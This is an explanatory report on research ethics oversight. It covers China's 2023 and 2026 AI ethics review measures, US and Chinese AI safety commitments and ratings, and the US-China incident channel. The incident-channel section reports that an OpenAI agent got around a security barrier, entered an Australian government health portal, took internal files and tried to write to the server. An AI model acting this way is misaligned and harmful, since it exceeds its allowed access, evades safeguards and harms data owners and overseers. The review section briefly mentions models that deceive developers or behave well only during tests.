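Most later studies have not measured whether ethics committees protect participants. The 43 studies of American committees examined in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) instead documented how committees work and how differently they judge similar research. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still urging the health department to find ways to measure committees' effectiveness.

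The best evidence is on how well participants understood the trials they joined. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) pooled 103 studies. About three quarters of participants knew that they could leave the trial, but only just over half understood that chance decided their treatment, and a similar share could name at least one risk. These figures had not improved in 30 years. Understanding might have been worse without committees, but their work on consent forms has evidently not solved the problem.

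Participants seem to feel free to refuse. In the 1990s, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) commissioned interviews with nearly 1,900 American patients and found little evidence that researchers had pressured them, and some had declined to take part. But some seriously ill patients expected far more from a study than it was likely to give them.

### Does research ethics depend on the post-war order?

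Moreno thinks the consent requirement depends on the idea that all people are equal, which international humanitarian law barely recognised before 1945. The judges at Nuremberg called consent "absolutely essential", and he takes this to mean essential for governing science in the new international order as well as for protecting individuals. The slides for his 2026 University of Miami lecture, *Absolutely Essential*, call bioethics "a creature and exemplar" of that order and the United States its "global hegemon".

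Little except moral disapproval enforces these norms worldwide, so Moreno believes they depend on political will. He sees that will weakening as nationalism grows (The MIT Press Reader). In his slides, he suggests that if the international order breaks up, governments may revise the standards on consent and prior review, or the standards may survive as a remnant. These two possibilities cover almost every outcome, so the past is a better test of his thesis.

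Some rules held before there was an international system of research ethics. In 1933 researchers from the Public Health Service were trying to find out how a form of encephalitis was spreading in St. Louis. They let themselves be bitten by mosquitoes that had fed on patients, and then wanted more subjects. The surgeon general asked Sanford Bates, the head of the federal prisons, for volunteers. Lederer writes that Bates refused because he thought prisoners could not consent freely. He had no treaty or ethics committee to support him, but he controlled access to the prisoners. His bureau later allowed studies of drug addiction on inmates, which might have helped some of them. The Public Health Service had also begun the Tuskegee study in Alabama in 1932, and nobody in a position like Bates's could deny it access to the men there.

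Research subjects fared badly even when the international order was strongest. The United States led the new institutions while its officials ran or paid for the experiments in Guatemala, Tuskegee and Cincinnati. Doctors' attitudes to telling patients the truth changed much later. In a 1961 survey cited in Moreno's slides, almost 90% of American doctors tended not to tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 98% said they usually told them. The international order had changed little in those 18 years, so American scandals, lawsuits and patients' demands are a more likely cause of the shift.

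East Germany and China are harder to interpret. East German hospitals asked for written consent when a Western client insisted, and China's 2023 rules referred to international ethical norms despite its rivalry with Washington. Neither country shared the liberal politics of the order Moreno describes, but both wanted to trade with countries that did. If trade between rivals shrinks, this reason to follow the rules weakens.

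Moreno's warning therefore applies best to protections that depend on American money or goodwill, such as foreign training programmes and the ethics conditions on research grants. Rules that a government needs for its own purposes should last longer. A Chinese or Russian drug regulator will want accurate trial records whatever happens to the United Nations, because false records can lead it to approve a useless drug, but it has much less reason to care whether participants understood the consent form.

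## How has China extended ethics review to AI?

China extended ethics committee review from medicine to AI in two steps. In 2023 the government put research on people, laboratory animals and certain algorithms under one kind of committee. In 2026 it issued separate measures for AI, which require a committee to approve ethically risky projects. The procedure closely resembles hospital ethics review, but most of the people it protects never meet the researchers, and its list of questions does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

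### One kind of committee for people, animals and algorithms

China's science ministry and nine other bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, issued trial measures for ethics review that took effect on 1 December 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures cover research on people or animals and any other work that may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The last category lets an ethics committee review an algorithm even if no human subject takes part.

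An organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have a committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, a term the measures do not define. The committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. Two thirds of the members present must approve a project, a larger share than the health commission's separate 2023 measures require.

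Seven kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts. Four are biomedical, such as altering the genes of human embryos or testing brain implants on patients. The other three are systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for situations where safety or health is at risk. The first violation listed is obtaining approval through fraud or forgery, as He Jiankui did.

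AI companies had a commercial reason to set up ethics committees. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, having a working one had become a vital criterion when companies registered their algorithms with the authorities. This is another case of conditional access, but here the government is controlling access to its own market.

### From the draft to the final measures

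The 2023 measures apply to every science and contain little specific to AI. The industry ministry and other bodies therefore published a draft for AI and took comments from 7 August to 22 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The final version is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, although the ministry didn't release it until 3 April.

Most of the 37 articles barely changed between the draft and the final measures. The table lists the main differences, using CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), and the official Chinese text of the final measures (2026).

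| Article | Draft, August 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3: Principles | Include intellectual property and accountability | Drops these two; adds privacy and security |
| 9: Who needs a committee | Organisations with the necessary means | Organisations that the 2023 measures oblige to have one |
| 11: Outside service centres | No rule against reviewing a project twice | May not carry out both the first and the second review of a project |
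| 12: Risk assessment | Covers intended use, misuse and abuse | Covers expected use; adds monitoring and early warning |
| 15: Questions for the committee | No separate heading for privacy | Separate headings for privacy and human well-being |
| 27: Emergencies | 36 hours for preparation before the second review | 36 hours for the first review itself |
| 32: Penalties | Under the law on scientific progress and other laws | Also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

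The change to Article 9 makes a company's duty to have an ethics committee depend on its work instead of its resources. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only for sensitive research, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* concludes that every company developing AI must now have one. A company without a committee can pay a service centre to review its project.

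The most important change for safety is in Article 12. The draft would have required a company to assess what a criminal might do with its model. The final version instead requires it to assess the risks of the "expected application". A committee may still raise misuse, because the list of what an assessment should include is open-ended, but the company no longer has to. The industry ministry's explanation of the measures (2026) does not mention the change. Companies may have objected that they could not foresee every abuse.

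### An autonomous system for a chemical plant

Suppose a private company wants to train a system that will run a chemical plant and shut down equipment without waiting for an operator. The project leader applies to the company's committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests, planned product and its users. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow research ethics rules.

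Two members could review a project no riskier than everyday life, but an AI system for a chemical plant needs a full meeting of at least five, including specialists in AI, its applications, ethics and law. They ask whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the company chose its training data sensibly and whether the system can cope with extreme conditions. They also check that operators can intervene, that the company explains how the system works, that logs make errors traceable and that personal data are safe.

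The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. The two-thirds rule of 2023 still applies, so if only five members attend, four must vote in favour. The company has three working days to appeal. If its grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

Because the system is highly autonomous and could endanger people, it also needs the second review. The company applies to the provincial authorities, who appoint a panel with at least five specialists in the field, as well as experts in ethics and law. Nobody from the company's own committee may take part. The panel has 30 days to give its opinion, and two thirds of all its members must agree. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion. The two reviews together take about two months if nobody extends a deadline. Within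 30 days of approval, the company must enter the project in a national register.

The committee then reviews the project generally at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for projects not on the list, and can suspend or end the work. If the company later decided to adapt the system to control hospital ventilators, the risks would change so much that both reviews would have to start again. In a public emergency, such as a large chemical leak, the committee would have 72 hours for the whole review and 36 hours for the part before the experts see it.

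A company can skip the second review if the government already registers or licenses its kind of system and checks the system's ethics in the process. The ministry says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies. It could cover many systems, since companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the internet regulator by 31 October 2026, according to the state broadcaster's website (央视网, 2026). Not all of these would have needed a second review, and it isn't clear how closely the regulator examines their ethics.

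### How does this differ from a hospital committee?

An application to an AI ethics committee, unlike one to a hospital committee, contains no consent form unless the company tests its system on people or uses their personal data. The committee is supposed to protect users, workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and anyone who might face an unfair automated decision. Protecting these groups was a smaller step for China than it would be for the United States, because Chinese medical committees already had to consider a study's effects on society.

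The membership rules are similar, and AI committees have the same trouble being independent of the institution that funds them. They may even have to judge the product their whole company depends on. Members must also keep technical secrets, so an outside member who thinks a model is dangerous may not be free to warn the public, though they can complain to the authorities.

Chinese ethics committees also vary widely in competence, according to the medical ethicist Liu Junrong, interviewed in Zhang Fan (2026), *AI与伦理* (AI and Ethics). Liu recommends that committees without the right specialist at least hire an adviser, and says review achieves little if researchers then ignore the approved plan. Liu was speaking about medicine, and most AI companies have far less experience with review.

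The AI measures also define minimal risk differently. The 2023 measures compare it to the risk of daily life or a health check-up, while the AI measures keep only daily life. This comparison suits a drug trial with 200 patients better than a chatbot with 100 million users. If the chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, the risk to each user is small, but 1,000 people are harmed. The measures do not specify whether a committee should consider the individual risk or the total harm.

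The six headings for review do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, model theft or models that deceive their developers. The closest heading is controllability, which includes whether users can guide the system and intervene. Reviewers checking this should notice a missing off switch, but they could approve a model that behaves well only during tests. A general-purpose chatbot would probably need a second review because it can influence public opinion, not because it might help someone make a weapon. It may not get a second review if its developer has filed it with the internet regulator.

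Such dangers are harder to catch because a committee that reviews a plan before training can't know what the finished model will be able to do. The project leader must report new risks promptly, but can report only the risks they find. Companies' separate safety commitments cover some of these dangers.

### What has happened since April 2026?

China's industry ministry (MIIT) started a six-month pilot on 1 June, in provinces that already had national zones for AI development. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, reports that each province nominated one or two cities. Provincial authorities had to organise at least three expert reviews, and the pilot was to produce more than five technical standards and a database of cases. The best-performing regions would receive publicity, funding and favourable policies.

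The ministry wanted to address algorithmic discrimination and users' emotional dependence on AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Three expert reviews are enough to test a procedure but far too few to show whether it makes AI safer. The rewards also give cities a reason to report success.

In August the vice minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organising reviews in several cities. The newspaper 成都商报 (2026) did not report how many projects the cities had reviewed or refused. The pilot ended on 30 November, and the cities were to submit reports afterwards.

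Soul, a social app company, set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June, the news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported. In July developers presented a new version of Yijian, an AI system that helps with ethics review. It previously covered basic research and now also covers AI, mainly for medical use. One of its supporters hopes to offer it to poorer countries, according to CCTV News (2026). Such a tool could help committees that lack specialists, but it could also make it easier to approve projects without reading the applications properly.

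On 27 November a national society for science and technology ethics opened at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xinhua's report on the opening (2026) cites both the gene-edited babies and the risks of AI as reasons for better ethical oversight. Jiang Xiaojuan, a specialist in social governance, told the society's first conference that the field had consensus but lacked action. Jiang said ethical principles were hard to apply because they had no concrete standards of measurement (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

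These announcements show that China is building institutions, but none names a project that a committee stopped or changed. Such a case would be much better evidence that the measures affect what companies do.

### Protection, industrial policy or political control?

Supporters present the measures as protection. In Yao (2026), *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, the industry expert Wei Yiming calls them an important extension of China's existing ethics system. Geopolitechs finds the criteria broadly similar to Western ones and compares the continuing reviews to the regulation of medicines. That comparison is too generous, because a drug regulator is independent of the company and examines trial results before a product goes on sale, whereas an AI developer's own committee makes the first decision, often before there is anything to test.

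The measures also support industry. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes their aims as high-quality industrial development and the prevention of risks. One chapter covers services for companies, such as training, advice and help for small firms. In the second review, experts must consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. The ministry in charge also promotes the AI industry, so it may hesitate to stop a promising project. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and policing the use of isotopes.

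CSET emphasises political control, summarising the draft as requiring organisations to confirm that their technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The measures do not mention the Party, and the six headings contain no question about political content. But the measures cover threats to public order, and systems that can mobilise public opinion are one of only three kinds that need a second review.

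Industrial policy explains most of the details, including the exemptions, the services and the lack of fines in the measures themselves. Political control best explains why the list includes influence on public opinion but not help with weapons. The reviews still offer useful protection whatever the ministry's motives, for example by checking whether operators can stop a chemical plant. Another country could adopt the committees and write a different list.

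### Ethics review of AI in the West

American ethics committees review little AI research because most of it has no human participants. Stanford University therefore created a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. Applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university had to explain how their project might harm society and how they would reduce the risk. They received no money until they had completed the review.

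The panel considered 41 proposals that year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve diverse people, unrepresentative data, and dual use, meaning that others could use the research to do harm. Dual use is close to the misuse that China dropped from its final text. In a survey, 58% of the researchers felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. These are self-reports, so they do not show that the projects became safer.

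The Stanford panel relies on research money for its influence, as American hospital committees did from 1974, so it has none over companies that pay for their own research. AI conferences have a different kind of influence, similar to that of medical journals. In 2020 the leading conference, NeurIPS, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and the next year it moved to a checklist. But companies can avoid such requirements by releasing a model without submitting a paper.

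Some Western companies have set up ethics boards voluntarily, with poor results. Google dissolved an outside AI council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, because of protests over its members. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. When the company announced plans for such drones in 2022, nine board members resigned, and Axon then paused the project. The board members had more influence by resigning publicly than by voting, but a Chinese committee member who resigned would still be bound by the duty of secrecy.

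## Which AI safety practices do the United States and China already share?

American and Chinese AI companies have made similar promises to test their most capable models for severe threats and to disclose what those models can and cannot do. Their conduct differs more, since the largest American developers publish safety frameworks and three leading Chinese developers do not. However, several American companies have weakened the strictest part of their frameworks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to tell each other about incidents, but they have not said publicly what counts as an incident.

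### Two sets of promises

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but none signed.

That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. DeepSeek was among them, and Zhipu signed again. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts.

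| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking one's own model to find severe threats (red-teaming) | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about capabilities, limits and risks | Yes | Yes |
| Internal structures responsible for security | Yes | Yes |
| Research on risks, and use of AI for global problems | Yes | Yes |
| Red lines, and steps to take if a model reaches one | The core of the text | Not a focus |
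| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
| Safety of open-source models | No specific clause | A specific clause |
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance guided by the Chinese industry ministry |

Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. The shared wording is better evidence of diffusion than the consent rules of Prussia, Germany and Soviet Russia, because governments may independently adopt similar rules after similar injuries but rarely write identical sentences by chance.

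The Chinese companies could have joined the Seoul commitments instead of writing their own. Singer sees a pattern, because China also launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. An idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. Similarly, the journals' rule on trial registration probably became easier for Beijing to support once a Chinese hospital ran the register.

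The red lines are the most important difference. A company might decide that it will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Without such a line, a company can test its model, find that dangerous ability and still be free to release it. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy and worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

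Both texts are voluntary, but the Chinese one may have a better chance of becoming law. The alliance behind it made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Its work has not yet led to regulations on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, which the industry ministry left off its 2026 list of questions for AI ethics committees.

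### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts, one of them from Beijing, then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

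The table shows the American and Chinese companies, counting London-based Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | C |
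| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

The American companies average 1.8 and the Chinese ones 0.7, but the groups overlap. The American company xAI scores below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral, a French company subject to the European Union's AI law, has the lowest score of the nine, 0.33. A company's nationality predicts its safety practices only roughly.

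The gap is widest in risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies fail. There is almost no gap on current harms, such as unsafe answers and poor privacy, where Z.ai and Alibaba do better than Meta and xAI. One likely reason is that Chinese regulators focus far more on what a chatbot tells its users than on whether it could help someone attack a power grid. The institute attributes much of the Chinese companies' rating to Chinese regulation.

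All five American companies have published safety frameworks, but none of the three Chinese companies has. The institute finds that the American frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Anthropic has gone furthest on outside checks by committing to third-party audits, and OpenAI leads in risk assessment partly because it works with a range of external testers.

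### Is the index fair to Chinese companies?

The index probably makes the Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they are. On several indicators, companies get credit for taking part in Western or international schemes, including the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, but none of the indicators listed counts signing the Chinese commitments. The survey also affects the scores. The five companies that answered it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are the five with the highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but a company that tests its models without telling anyone will get a poor grade for testing.

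Chinese state institutes also test models, so some evidence about a Chinese model's dangers may exist outside the company that built it. But as long as the results stay private, this testing is a weak defence and cannot reassure foreign governments that worry about the model.

Two Chinese examples show that the country's politics do not rule out work on severe risks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The companies' 2024 commitments lacked such lines. But a research institute can set strict limits more easily than a company that has to sell its models.

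The other example is Moonshot, a Chinese developer that the index does not cover, which gave up some of its model's hacking ability. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. In November Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can now train the missing material back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

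Even so, Moonshot accepted a measurable loss, which is better evidence of changed conduct than a signature.

### Promises that companies dropped

Z.ai is the clearest case of decoupling. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but two years later it still had not published the kind of framework that the commitments were meant to produce. Alibaba and DeepSeek are less clear cases, because they never signed the Seoul commitments and the Chinese text did not centre on red lines. But they did promise to be open about their models' risks, and their record on that is poor.

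The American companies mostly adopted the practice and then loosened it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause as their models approach a red line, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Openly rewriting a rule is more honest than decoupling in the strict sense, which means keeping the rule and ignoring it, but the public has less protection either way.

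Competition explains much of the retreat. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to one that continues, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one too. A pause would be the American companies' strictest safety measure, but they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. That would in effect require an agreement with China, and none exists. None of the companies has offered to stop first, and their proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would end it.

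The institute criticises the Chinese companies for the opposite fault, saying that leaving the gravest risks entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity". That criticism is fair while Chinese rules contain so little about such risks. However, governments can impose restrictions that companies will not impose on themselves. No company's framework stopped the public release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, but within days, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security.

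Overall grades have fallen for both American and Chinese companies since the winter of 2025. Grades fell for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and only Meta's improved. Part of the decline may come from two indicators the institute added, on military use and safety incidents.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Starting in 2023, Britain and the United States founded government institutes to study the risks of advanced AI and test companies' models. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

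A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. The subject became more respectable in China when prominent Chinese experts took part in the British summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. After the first foreign AI safety institutes opened, the group built a Chinese body through which it could talk to them. The body's leading figures already had good connections abroad and in Beijing. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

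CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, not a new agency. Tsinghua University is at its centre and supplies its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of the two, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had announced the companies' commitments two months earlier. CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports it, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

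As of June 2025, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It showed few signs of taking on duties at home and did not test models itself. Some of its members do run tests, ranging from checks for answers that harm China's national image to checks on whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes hard to judge.

Singer and colleagues see the association as proof that ideas about AI safety can cross political systems without a treaty. The ideas did cross, carried by people who knew each other from conferences, much as doctors trained abroad brought ethics committees home. But these people had not brought the most useful part of the British model, a public body that examines a company's system before release. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in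 international forums, which is closer to emulation than to learning. The American institute had meanwhile become less of a model to copy, because the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and emphasised AI's opportunities more than its dangers.

### The incident channel

The governments acted more slowly than the scientists. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to an AI dialogue after meeting near San Francisco in 2023, and officials first met for it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the two countries agreed again to hold a dialogue, according to a timeline by the state broadcaster CCTV's *世界周刊* (World Weekly, 2026).

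Officials then discussed AI during trade negotiations in September. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

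The official accounts of the visit match closely, except on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The Chinese announcement still called it artificial intelligence (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

The White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That standard would leave each government to decide what threatens the other. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running in early October. Six weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI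 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Chris Lehane of OpenAI has compared the idea to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, a link for coded telegrams that opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is useful, but American and Soviet leaders commanded their own missiles, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a private company that has not noticed it.

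CCTV describes a case of this kind. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security barrier. It got around the barrier, entered a government health institute's portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this only in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American system, and Washington could not have explained it for about two months because OpenAI did not know about it either.

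The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding once one side asks for an explanation. If Chinese officials found the intrusion themselves, they could use the channel to demand an explanation before retaliating. A country is less likely to send an unprompted warning, because that would show a rival what its models can do and where its controls failed.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

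Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller version of the report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), specifies that he meant tests before release. Sharing these methods would have been the closest the two governments had come to sharing a safety practice as well as a principle.

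Bessent afterwards announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention any exchange of testing methods. It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place as a separate session. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it in the Chinese magazine Caixin as scheduled for that month. Abiri thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

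Bessent described the military agreement in two ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human. Only the second version would allow a general to approve an attack and let a swarm of drones choose its own targets. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. According to a Caixin headline from the day of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, which is broader and vaguer than either of Bessent's versions.

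Human involvement protects people only if the human checks the machine's output. CCTV, citing CNN, reports that an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The navy was preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found the mistake. Journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. The Future of Life Institute writes that Amodei did not know how the military had used the company's system, but said the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, would not have ruled out that strike either.

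### How far do Trump and Xi agree?

Xi and Trump both want to keep talking about AI without slowing its development. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and should not be on guard against each other. He also called for joint efforts against misuse and for human control of the technology. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, published by Yicai (2026), Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. In American reports, Trump sounded more reserved and said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

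Bessent made the same argument after Shenzhen. He said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His government also further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. Bessent insisted that none of this affected the military pledge. He may be right, since a rule against launching a major attack without human involvement would barely slow either country in the AI race. Sharing test methods would be harder, because a good test for a dangerous ability also shows a rival how advanced one's own models are.

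Another weakness is that the dialogue is part of the trade talks. This gives AI a regular spot on the agenda of officials who meet often, but it also exposes the subject to disputes over tariffs. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Its future probably depends on their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful in the same report, describing the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

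### Rival forums

The United States and China disagree more about who else should have a say. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports the dialogue but has said it must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum and regards its talks with the United States as an addition, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

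Each country is also gathering partners. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. In November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about the agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and to drawing ideological lines in AI, according to China News Service (2026). The objection is less convincing because China is founding its own organisation, although one open to any country would differ from a supply agreement among ten.

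China's preference for the United Nations is partly self-interested. Many UN members want access to AI more than they want limits on it, and it suits China to use a forum where the United States has one vote among many. But the American position leaves most countries with no say over systems that could harm their citizens. For example, Australia, whose health data the OpenAI agent accessed, has no part in the channel between the United States and China.

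Britain is trying to bring the United States and China into one forum on AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. The United States and China have already endorsed human control in some form and agreed to tell each other about incidents, so independent checks are likely to be the hardest part. American and Chinese companies would have to let outsiders examine their models, and the Trump administration has already told the G20 to stay out of governing AI.

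## Which routes could carry AI safety rules between rivals?

Medicine may be a misleading model for AI. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists four things that medicine has and AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient first. Their profession has a long history that shows what a good doctor does. They can use tested methods to apply principles to particular cases, and courts and medical boards can punish them for negligence. An AI company owes its main duty to its shareholders, and its work has no equivalent of the patient.

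By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, and many of them resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought that agreement on vague words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hid deep political differences. He also cited a meta-analysis that found a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture. Enforcement is hard in computing because a professional association can expel software engineers but can't stop them from working.

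### Did medicine have these advantages?

The history of medical research weakens part of this argument. A doctor who treats a patient wants the patient to recover, but a doctor who runs an experiment also wants a result, and the two aims can conflict. The doctors in the Tuskegee study belonged to the profession that Mittelstadt describes, and they withheld penicillin anyway. American research subjects gained more dependable protection only when the government made research funding and market access depend on following the rules.

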